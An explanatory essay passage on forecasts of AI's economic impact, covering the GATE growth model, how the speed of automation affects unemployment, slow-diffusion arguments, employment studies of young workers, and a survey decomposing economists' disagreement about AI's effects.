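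Potlogea and Ho report growth by the share of tasks that AI can do, so their results depend much less on when AI reaches each level. With the default settings, growth in world output may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, but it doesn't exceed 30 percent a year until AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. They then add three obstacles: displaced workers can't move to other tasks, investors are unsure whether AI will ever get past 30 percent of tasks, and AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

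Those tests changed the obstacles but not T. A higher T would delay the same stages, though the growth rates would probably not stay exactly the same, because investors build more data centres in advance when they expect full automation sooner.

Output can grow 20 percent a year while people still do 70 percent of tasks, even with weak links, because weak links limit the level of output and growth can be fast while output is well below that limit. With GATE's elasticity and workers who can move freely, automating 30 percent of tasks would let output reach at most about 2.5 times its starting level, if other capital kept pace. Reaching that level would take about five years at 20 percent a year, and in GATE AI has taken over more tasks by then. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task, so its bottlenecks always disappear eventually, and the model can't be used to test whether real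 ones will.

The model's results for specific years are plainly wrong. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, a year when a $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres was big news. Epoch AI says in its guide to the model that the outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

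A higher T might account for part of the investment gap. But making investors uncertain and cutting their share of the benefits only lowered the initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the real figure. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main reason for the gap, and they accept that investors may see something the model lacks. Possibilities include a shortage of training data and the need for robots to do physical work, which GATE treats as unnecessary. The technical paper also cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. If they did, and better software didn't make up the difference, automation might stop partway rather than just arrive late.

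The general pattern is also less certain than it sounds. Epoch AI says in its announcement of the *GATE* model (2025) that growth rises to between two and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year while AI automates the economy. That range is too wide to guide a budget, but it still rules out many outcomes. If AI could do 40 percent of the world's tasks, firms had put it to work on them, and growth had stayed near 3 percent, no choice of T would make the model fit. GATE can't be used to predict pay in that world, because it doesn't calculate wages.

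## When does speed change the outcome and not only the date?

If everything in an economy slowed down by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same order, only later. AI might take twice as long to learn office work, but firms would also take twice as long to lay people off, and those people would take twice as long to find new jobs. But in a real economy, many processes take the same time however quickly AI improves. A nursing degree takes three or four years, for example, and a US senator's term lasts six.

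Speed changes the outcome when AI can outpace one of these processes. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, wages collapse if automation gets too far ahead of investment. After mass layoffs, the outcome would also depend on whether hiring, places on training courses and governments' capacity to pay benefits could keep up with the number of displaced workers.

### Losing the same jobs in ten years or two

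Suppose AI eliminates 20 percent of all jobs, and each displaced worker needs six months to find another one. Then

share out of work = share displaced each year × years needed to find a job.

If the losses take ten years, AI displaces 2 percent of the workforce a year, and about 1 percent is out of work because of AI at any time. If they take two years, AI displaces 10 percent a year, and 5 percent is out of work. Ordinary unemployment of 4 percent would bring the total to 5 percent in the slow case and 9 percent in the fast one, close to the American peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

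So far, speed has only concentrated the harm. Having 1 percent of the workforce out of work for ten years adds up to the same total unemployment as having 5 percent out of work for two. But finding a job is unlikely to still take six months when five times as many people are looking. Suppose employers can hire displaced workers at a rate of at most 4 percent of the workforce a year. They never reach that limit in the slow case, but in the fast case the share out of work climbs to about 12 percent by the end of the second year and takes roughly three more years to come down. The total time people spend out of work is then more than three times what it is in the slow case, although AI has eliminated the same jobs.

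Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which covers a six-month job search but only half of a year-long one. People spend less once their benefits run out, so if faster layoffs make searches longer, they could strengthen the feedback in Citrini's spending loop.

| Invented example | Jobs lost over ten years | Jobs lost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Out of work at any time, six-month search | 1% | 5% |
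| Out of work at any time, one-year search | 2% | 10% |
| Workers retrained by the end, with places for 1% of the workforce a year | 10% | 2% |
| Jobs already gone when a law takes effect after two years | 4% | 20% |

If colleges offer the same number of places each year, they could retrain half of the displaced workers in the slow case but only a tenth in the fast one. People who lose their jobs late in a slow transition can also see which occupations have survived and choose courses accordingly.

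Unemployment reduces governments' tax revenue just as they have to pay more in benefits. A national government can borrow to get through a short peak, but most American states have to balance their budgets. A peak five times as high could force states to cut jobs or raise taxes, which would add to the job losses.

Citrini's claim that policy lags behind AI describes another such race. A law that takes two years to pass would arrive in time for most of the people affected by a ten-year transition, but too late to prevent any losses in a two-year one. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues' advice that workforce policy can respond to job losses once they show up in the data is less useful in a fast transition. They acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, events could overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

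However, the speed of change can affect how quickly politicians respond. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. If 5 percent of workers lost their jobs in one month, Congress might act quickly. The same losses over ten years would give it more time to respond but might never seem urgent.

An occupation shrinks most gently when retiring workers aren't replaced. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an occupation could lose half its jobs over 20 years without layoffs. If the same loss happened over two years, retirements would cover only a tenth of it. The slower decline still hurts young people who had hoped to enter the occupation.

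### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect an outcome closer to the slow case. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compared AI to electricity and predicted profound effects that would take decades. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.

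Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last may be the slowest. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although the downsides of not modernising are obvious. Making AI more capable wouldn't remove barriers like this. They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

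Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter, labour productivity rises by only about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. These figures describe chatbots from a year or more ago, so they are better evidence that use lags behind access than of how large the gap is today.

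Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about mechanism, not speed. They think AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier technologies had already made those parts efficient. In a legal dispute, both sides might use AI to produce more documents without improving the verdict. If so, faster adoption would only bring the same disappointing result sooner.

Radiology is a hard case to classify. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan shows projections that employment in radiology will grow for decades, and doubts that this is because radiologists have some identifiable ability that AI lacks. Hospitals may be slow to change, or a radiologist's job may involve more than the separate tasks on which researchers test AI. A predicted date for automating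 radiology would be too early if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, radiology might never be automated.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They see their view as partly a recommendation, since slow diffusion would give people many chances to influence how AI is used, and their choices could lead to very different futures. So speed affects the outcome in their account too. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

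Electrification is the standard example of slow diffusion. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, explains why factories took decades to benefit from it. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the overhead shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant.

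The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. He argued that in both cases organisations needed time to restructure around a technology that already existed. His analogy supports a delay for AI, but not necessarily such a long one. A factory owner has good reason to wait until the old building wears out, which may take decades, but a firm could reorganise how it approves invoices without replacing a building.

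The productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why productivity may look worse before it improves. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves five of them from serving customers to reorganising its work around AI. Sales fall by 5 percent, and so does measured productivity. The five are building something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. Three years later, the firm sells 15 percent more than at the start with the same staff. A graph of its measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

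Economists can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. They can test it by checking whether the firms that spent the most on training and reorganisation later improve the most. If those firms see no benefit after several years, productivity is probably as weak as the figures suggest.

### Why AI could spread faster

A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of users almost immediately. Office workers already have the computers they need to use AI, and most of the new equipment goes into data centres, each of which can serve thousands of firms. In the 1990s, by contrast, many people had to wait for PC prices to fall, and then had slow connections and few websites to visit, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall.

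The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has been adopted faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The transition could therefore happen at very different speeds in countries with access to the same models.

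Narayanan and Kapoor, who insist that "deployment is not diffusion", concede only that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

AI might also help to install itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent could write the software that connects it to a firm's accounts, move old records into a new system and draft instructions for staff. How much this helps depends on which steps cause the delay. If a firm needs six months for technical work and another six for legal review and staff agreements, and AI cuts the technical work by 90 percent, the whole process falls from 12 months to 6.6, which is less than twice as fast.

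New firms could avoid some of the remaining delay. A company that starts with AI agents has no old departments to reorganise, just as the owner of a new factory could build it around electric motors from the start. The company would still need customers and, in some industries, a licence. If such firms grew quickly, established companies might have to adopt AI faster or lose business. However, OpenAI has sent engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere put AI to use, which suggests that AI could not then do most of the installation itself. If suppliers needed fewer of these engineers per customer each year, that would be good evidence that AI was doing more of the installation.

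### What the employment figures show

The US Census Bureau asks firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they use AI. Repeated surveys like this can help show how quickly firms adopt it, but a firm that uses AI once a week and one that has automated a department would both count as users. They also can't show what happens to particular groups of workers, which payroll records can show much better.

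*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

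The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months. That is quick for a labour market, but the affected group is small. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent over the whole period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample leaves out firms that closed, so it overstates growth. Even so, these figures do not resemble the slow case in the example above, a loss of 2 percent of all jobs a year.

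The gap comes from weaker hiring, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Falling employment among young workers was associated only with the first group. This is their best evidence for a mechanism, because other causes, such as high interest rates, wouldn't obviously hurt young people most in the jobs that AI automates.

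The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percent relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the difference was 9 percent. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19 percent to a rise of 3 percent. Education might be the real explanation, or it might be part of how AI has its effect, since degrees teach the kind of written-down knowledge that AI handles well.

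Timing raises another doubt. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the US and the UK that began in 2022, though ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found some divergence before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, as did other American studies they cite. They argue that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just a return to normal.

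Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, test the mechanism more directly by asking Danish workers whether they use AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how earnings and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings and hours.

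Young workers in exposed occupations had lost ground in Denmark too, but the employers who had adopted AI did not cause the decline. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and dismissed young people at much the same rates as other workplaces. If chatbots were replacing junior workers, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged their use. This similarity is the strongest evidence against attributing the American gap directly to AI use, at least up to the end of 2024.

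The Danish results also fit parts of the slow-diffusion account. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, bought their own versions and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work, but only 28 percent did so daily. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employers were paying for training and oversight with no visible effect yet on pay or hours, which Humlum and Vestergaard compare to the bottom of a J-curve. Their data can't show whether an upswing will follow.

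Both studies could be right. The Danish records end in December 2024, while the American ones run for another 18 months, during which AI agents improved a great deal. Employers might also have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss this, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. If employers did this, the speed they expect would already be affecting young people's careers, even if adoption turned out to be slow.

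Extending the Danish comparison to 2026 would help separate these explanations. If AI replaces juniors after a delay, firms that use AI should by now be hiring fewer of them than similar firms that don't. If the gap has widened equally in both groups, either expectations or something unrelated to AI is the cause.

### A lag as long as a working life

Slow change can be harmful too, and the Engels' pause in early industrial Britain is the best-known example. According to Lichtenberg, Friedrich Engels noticed at the time that wages were stagnating while output grew. Robert Allen estimated in a 2009 paper that output per worker rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages barely moved and the rate of profit doubled.

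Allen's explanation involves a race much like the one in Korinek and Suh's model. New technology made factories and machines more valuable, so their owners earned higher profits. Building enough of them took decades, because most of the money came from what those owners saved. Wages started to rise with output only once investment had caught up. In Allen's view, the growing inequality helped finance industrialisation. War and expensive food probably also held down living standards in those years, so we can't safely attribute the whole pause to machines.

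British workers were far better off in 1900 than in 1800, but the gains came too late for someone who worked from 1800 to 1840. If wages had kept pace with output over those 40 years, that worker would have earned about 17 percent more in total, or roughly seven extra years' pay. An economist who compared only 1800 and 1900 would miss this loss.

A lag can also change who owns what at the end. Suppose AI holds wages down for 15 years before they recover fully. Households that depend on wages may sell their homes or spend their retirement savings to cover their expenses, and people with income from capital can buy the assets these households sell. Wages would end up the same as if the fall had never happened, but wealth would be more concentrated, and the children of the two groups would start life in very different financial positions.

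Slowing AI down would help in these cases only if it gave investment, retraining or the law time to catch up. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have made a related case for adopting a technology gradually when it might do lasting damage. But delay also harms people. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and hospitals take ten years longer than necessary to adopt it, 10,000 people die preventable deaths, even though every hospital eventually uses it.

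## Do experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do?

Like the two forecasters of junior hiring, two economists can give the same growth forecast and still disagree about AI progress and its effects. To separate these disagreements, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people how likely different levels of AI progress were and what would happen to the American economy at each level (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

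The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, mostly from the top 2 percent of the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied.

Each respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

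| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all that take a person five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |

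These descriptions specify what AI can do but not how widely it is used. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of such systems. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which sets a maximum cost for AI but no minimum. An employer saves nothing by replacing a paralegal with AI that costs the same, but saves nearly her whole salary if the AI costs a hundredth as much. In Acemoglu's formula, the productivity gain at equal cost is zero, so two economists who assume different prices could forecast very different growth from the same description.

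Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for AI in 2030. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality in each scenario, and gave unconditional forecasts that took account of everything they believed, including how likely each scenario was. For some outcomes, they gave a range as well as a best guess, but only in the unconditional forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

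### Modest growth, even with rapid AI

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Without assuming any particular scenario, their median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. If the rapid scenario occurred, their median forecast was 3.3 percent a year for the earlier period and 3.5 percent for the later one.

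| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, unconditional | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid | Labour force participation in 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 18% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives growth of around 4 percent in the rapid scenario, which is the median for economists and AI experts together. The economists alone were more cautious, and also very unsure. Their 80 percent interval, which should contain the true figure four times out of five, ran from 1 to 7 percent. (Each end is the median of the economists' answers.)

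In the rapid scenario, growth gradually rises by an extra percentage point, to 3.5 percent, which would make the American economy in 2050 about 25 percent larger than in the economists' unconditional forecast. Such a long boom would have a precedent. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the US last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001.

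Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3 percent when no scenario was specified and 55 percent in the rapid scenario (80 percent interval: 45.5 to 61 percent). Even in the slow scenario they expected a fall to 59.2 percent, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios to AI and convert it into about 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

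In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected unemployment of 6 percent in 2030, with an 80 percent interval that reached 9.9 percent. Citrini's 10.2 percent is just above that interval, even though the rapid scenario assumes far better AI than Citrini's story requires. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of national wealth by 2050 in that scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023, but they thought the typical household's income would rise faster with rapid AI than without it.

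In their written explanations for these modest growth forecasts, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others cited trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips. Some thought unrest or a catastrophe could reduce growth in the rapid scenario.

At least a quarter of the AI experts expected much faster growth in the rapid scenario, forecasting 10 percent a year or more for 2045–2049. But no group's median forecast came near the 30 percent a year that some researchers have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

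Economists and the public disagreed more about policy than about growth. Only 14 percent of economists supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public, while 72 percent of economists supported retraining. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists expected retraining to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, or about 2.8 million people. The AI Futures Project rejected retraining because it assumed AI would soon do the new jobs too, whereas these economists evidently think many jobs would remain.

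The sample may not represent economists in general. The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for their fame, such as Nobel prize winners, and only 35 percent were from North America, although the questions were about the US. Adjusting the weights for experience and region made little difference to most results. But the adjustment can't correct for the possibility that economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may have a different outlook from other economists.

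### How the variance decomposition works

Variance measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is, as the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance of the scenarios' means.

Suppose rapid AI progress has a 20 percent chance, and economic growth averages 4 percent with it and 2 percent without it. The overall mean is then 2.4 percent. Within each scenario, growth varies for other reasons, with a variance of 2.25. The variance between the scenario means is 0.2 × (4 − 2.4)² + 0.8 × (2 − 2.4)² = 0.64. The total variance is therefore 2.89, and the difference between scenarios accounts for 22 percent of it.

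Karger and colleagues applied this to the economists' forecasts of growth, participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality. They had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents hadn't given ranges for those two. For growth, the difference between the rapid scenario and the rest accounted for 5.1 percent of the variance in 2025–2029 and 5.3 percent in 2045–2049. The share is small because the economists thought rapid AI progress was unlikely and expected it to make only a modest difference. Given a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, a 5.1 percent share implies that they expected growth in 2025–2029 to average about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it.

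That share would be above zero even if all 69 economists gave identical answers, so it doesn't measure disagreement. The researchers measured disagreement by splitting each part again, into each economist's own uncertainty and the differences between economists.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
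| Economists disagree about what would happen in a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, not about how fast it will improve. In forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, about 84 percent of the variance comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 percent.

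### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differ mainly over how quickly AI will improve, and less over how fast firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace people.

Published models fit his view fairly well. Acemoglu's small estimate and the explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek's work come from similar theories, but Acemoglu applied his to AI that can do a few more tasks, while Trammell and Korinek considered AI that can do nearly all of them. If Acemoglu assumed that AI could do all production and research, his forecast might move much closer to theirs.

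But Cunningham's view doesn't explain one difference between the survey's groups. The AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 16 percent chance and the economists gave it 14 percent, yet the AI experts' growth forecast for that scenario in 2045–2049 was nearly two percentage points higher. If the economists raised their probability to 16 percent and changed nothing else, their average growth forecast would rise by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

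The researchers found similar evidence in February 2026, when they gave a shorter version of the survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI every month. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but the median unconditional forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent in both. The matching forecasts are not very surprising, because if rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, making it ten percentage points more likely raises the average forecast by only 0.1 percentage points.

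Cunningham and Karger's team could both be right about different people. Karger's team accepts that its sample may leave out people with the most extreme expectations, and that even the rapid scenario may fall short of what those people expect. Someone who expects AI to far exceed human ability by 2030 can only choose the rapid scenario. If that person forecasts 20 percent growth in that scenario and an economist forecasts 3 percent, the decomposition counts the gap as a disagreement about effects, even though the two are imagining different AI.

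### How much of the disagreement is about highly capable AI?

According to the paper's abstract, experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems". The detailed figures support that claim less than the headline comparison does. Of the 16.1 percent for growth in 2025–2029, only 5.6 percentage points come from the rapid scenario, and the other 10.5 come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios. For participation in 2050, the rapid scenario contributes 7.4 percentage points of the 39.7 percent.

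The moderate scenario still describes impressive AI, so some of that larger part may be disagreement about what AI would do. But economists also disagree about immigration, trade and retirement, and would do so even without language models. Two economists who expect 1.5 and 2.2 percent growth in the slow scenario may therefore agree about AI.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Suppose two economists agree about the rapid scenario, but one thinks slow progress is more likely than moderate progress and the other thinks the reverse. Their forecasts for the merged scenario will differ even if they agree about the effects of each. This probably matters little for 2025–2029. The economists' median forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so an economist who gives the slow scenario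 a 70 percent chance, if AI progress isn't rapid, will forecast 0.3 points less growth than one who gives it 20 percent.

The method also weights the two kinds of disagreement differently, as four invented economists show.

| | Chance of rapid AI | Growth with it | Growth without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 30% | 4% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Cara | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
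| Dan | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |

Ana and Ben disagree only about AI progress, and Cara and Dan only about its effects. Each pair's overall forecasts are 0.4 points apart. The decomposition assigns Ana and Ben's disagreement a variance of 0.04, because each is 0.2 points from their shared average, and Cara and Dan's a variance of 0.2, because each is one point from their average in a scenario with a 20 percent chance. The disagreement about effects therefore looks five times as large, even though both pairs' overall forecasts are equally far apart.

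The mathematics is correct. Cara and Dan would be far apart if rapid AI arrived, and a government preparing for that case would want to know it. But an explanation of why economists' overall forecasts differ should give the rapid scenario less weight. Multiplying its 5.6 percent by its 14 percent chance reduces it to about 0.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for disagreement about which scenario will happen. Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI therefore still matters more than disagreement about its likelihood, but the ratio is less than three to one rather than more than 50 to one. The same adjustment lowers the 10.5 percent from the other scenarios only to about 9 percent, so most of the difference between economists' overall forecasts for this decade seems to have little to do with rapid AI. These figures are rough because they assume that economists' views on the different scenarios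 are unrelated.

### The dates inside the scenarios

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the earlier growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. Even if rapid AI arrived exactly as described, it might not exist for most of the forecast period. An economist who expected it to triple growth as soon as it arrived could still reasonably forecast 3 percent for those years. The 5.1 percent share is therefore weak evidence about how much such AI would eventually matter.

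The later forecasts have a different problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and don't cover AI progress in the 15 years before the forecast period begins. Two respondents could both think the slow scenario likely, while one expects AI to reach the rapid level by 2035 and the other expects progress to stop in 2030. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, as Cunningham suggests, but the decomposition counts their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about AI's effects.

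In the slow scenario, the AI experts' median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 was 2.6 percent, compared with the economists' 2.0 percent. In the moderate scenario, the AI experts expected 4.0 percent and the economists 2.8 percent. The AI experts may think that even modest AI has large effects, or they may expect AI to improve quickly after a slow start. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

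Researchers could reduce both problems by asking about a period that begins when AI reaches a given level. They might ask how much the economy would grow in the ten years after AI could do everything in the rapid description, whether that happened in 2030 or 2045. Respondents who disagreed about the date could still give comparable answers about the effect. The question would have to specify how far AI improves during those ten years, or the same ambiguity would remain.

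### Can people imagine the world they are asked to assume?

The quality of a conditional forecast depends on how accurately the respondent pictures the condition. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents at no greater cost. Yet the economists' median forecast was that business and analytical jobs would make up 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as in 2025. They may think new office jobs would replace the old ones, or that customers and courts would insist on human workers. They may also have pictured a milder scenario than the one described.

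Karger and colleagues think respondents understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Respondents whose written explanations departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That fits poorly with the economists' own job forecasts, because one would expect slower robotics to mean that office jobs lose more. For 2050, the economists' unconditional forecast puts skilled trade and industrial jobs at 11 percent of all jobs, falling to 8 percent if AI progress is rapid. The share of business and analytical jobs falls only from 22 to 20 percent.

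The economists' forecasts for individual occupations raise the same doubt. Respondents ranked occupations by how much employment would change by 2030. The rankings were not clearly different when respondents assumed rapid AI progress, and occupations with many tasks that language models could speed up fared no worse in them than others. Such an occupation can grow if lower prices attract enough customers, and the sample was small. Still, one might expect such a drastic assumption to change the rankings.

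The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth and employment, which the researchers suggest may have kept forecasts too close to history. Hiding the charts from half of the respondents would be an easy test. Asking the other half to write a detailed story about the rapid scenario before forecasting would make them think about it for longer, but it could push their answers too far in the other direction. This happened when Philip Tetlock, one of the paper's authors, had experts imagine possible futures for Canada.

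Some answers contradicted each other. For example, a respondent might give rapid AI a 30 percent chance and expect 10 percent growth if it happens, but give an unconditional range of 1 to 4 percent. A 30 percent chance of such high growth has to raise the top of that range above 4 percent. Karger and colleagues invited respondents to fix inconsistent forecasts and excluded the remaining impossible combinations from the decomposition.

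For growth, this removed 7 percent of economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 and 16 percent for 2045–2049, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives a range of 11 to 21 percent across all outcomes and dates, which doesn't match the 7 percent figure. Among the public, it removed about 40 percent. The excluded forecasts will tend to be those in which rapid AI changes a great deal, so leaving them out may understate how important respondents believe AI progress is. The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when they pooled them, which has a similar effect for the most optimistic AI experts.

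### Effects or speed of adoption?

Economists who assume the same AI capabilities can still disagree about how much a firm gains by using AI and about how many firms will use it by 2050. Even a perfect measure of disagreement within a scenario would combine the two. Karger and colleagues describe both as disagreement about economic effects, but only the size of the gain concerns the mechanism.

Suppose two economists both expect rapid AI to add one percentage point a year to growth. One thinks 5 percent of all work will move to AI each year and become 20 percent cheaper. The other thinks only 1.25 percent will move each year but will become 80 percent cheaper. In both cases, multiplying the two figures gives one percent a year, so they would give the same survey answer. But under the first forecast, all work has moved after 20 years, for a total gain of roughly 20 percent, while under the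 second, the process could last 80 years and bring roughly 80 percent.

The survey's only measure of adoption is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which was about 3 percent in 2024. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected it to reach 62 percent by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33 percent. Yet the superforecasters predicted slightly higher growth, 4.0 percent compared with 3.5 percent. They may expect more benefit from each hour of use. They may also expect AI to do more work with no person involved, which this measure wouldn't count.

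A better survey would include separate questions about when AI will reach a given level of capability, what share of work firms will give it five and 15 years later, and how much output will rise once firms have given it half of their work. Economists who disagreed only about the first two would be disagreeing about timing and adoption. Better evidence about AI progress or the spread of AI through firms would not settle a disagreement about the third.

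## What have dated scenarios got right and wrong so far?

The economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" predicted that by 2030 living standards would be four to eight times as high and the working week would be about 15 hours, according to Silicon Canals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits Keynes with correctly predicting a large increase in wealth when a fifth of British workers were unemployed. He was much less accurate about hours. AIER, an American economics institute, puts the average British working week at 45 hours around 1930 and 32 hours today, so it has fallen by less than half as much as he expected.

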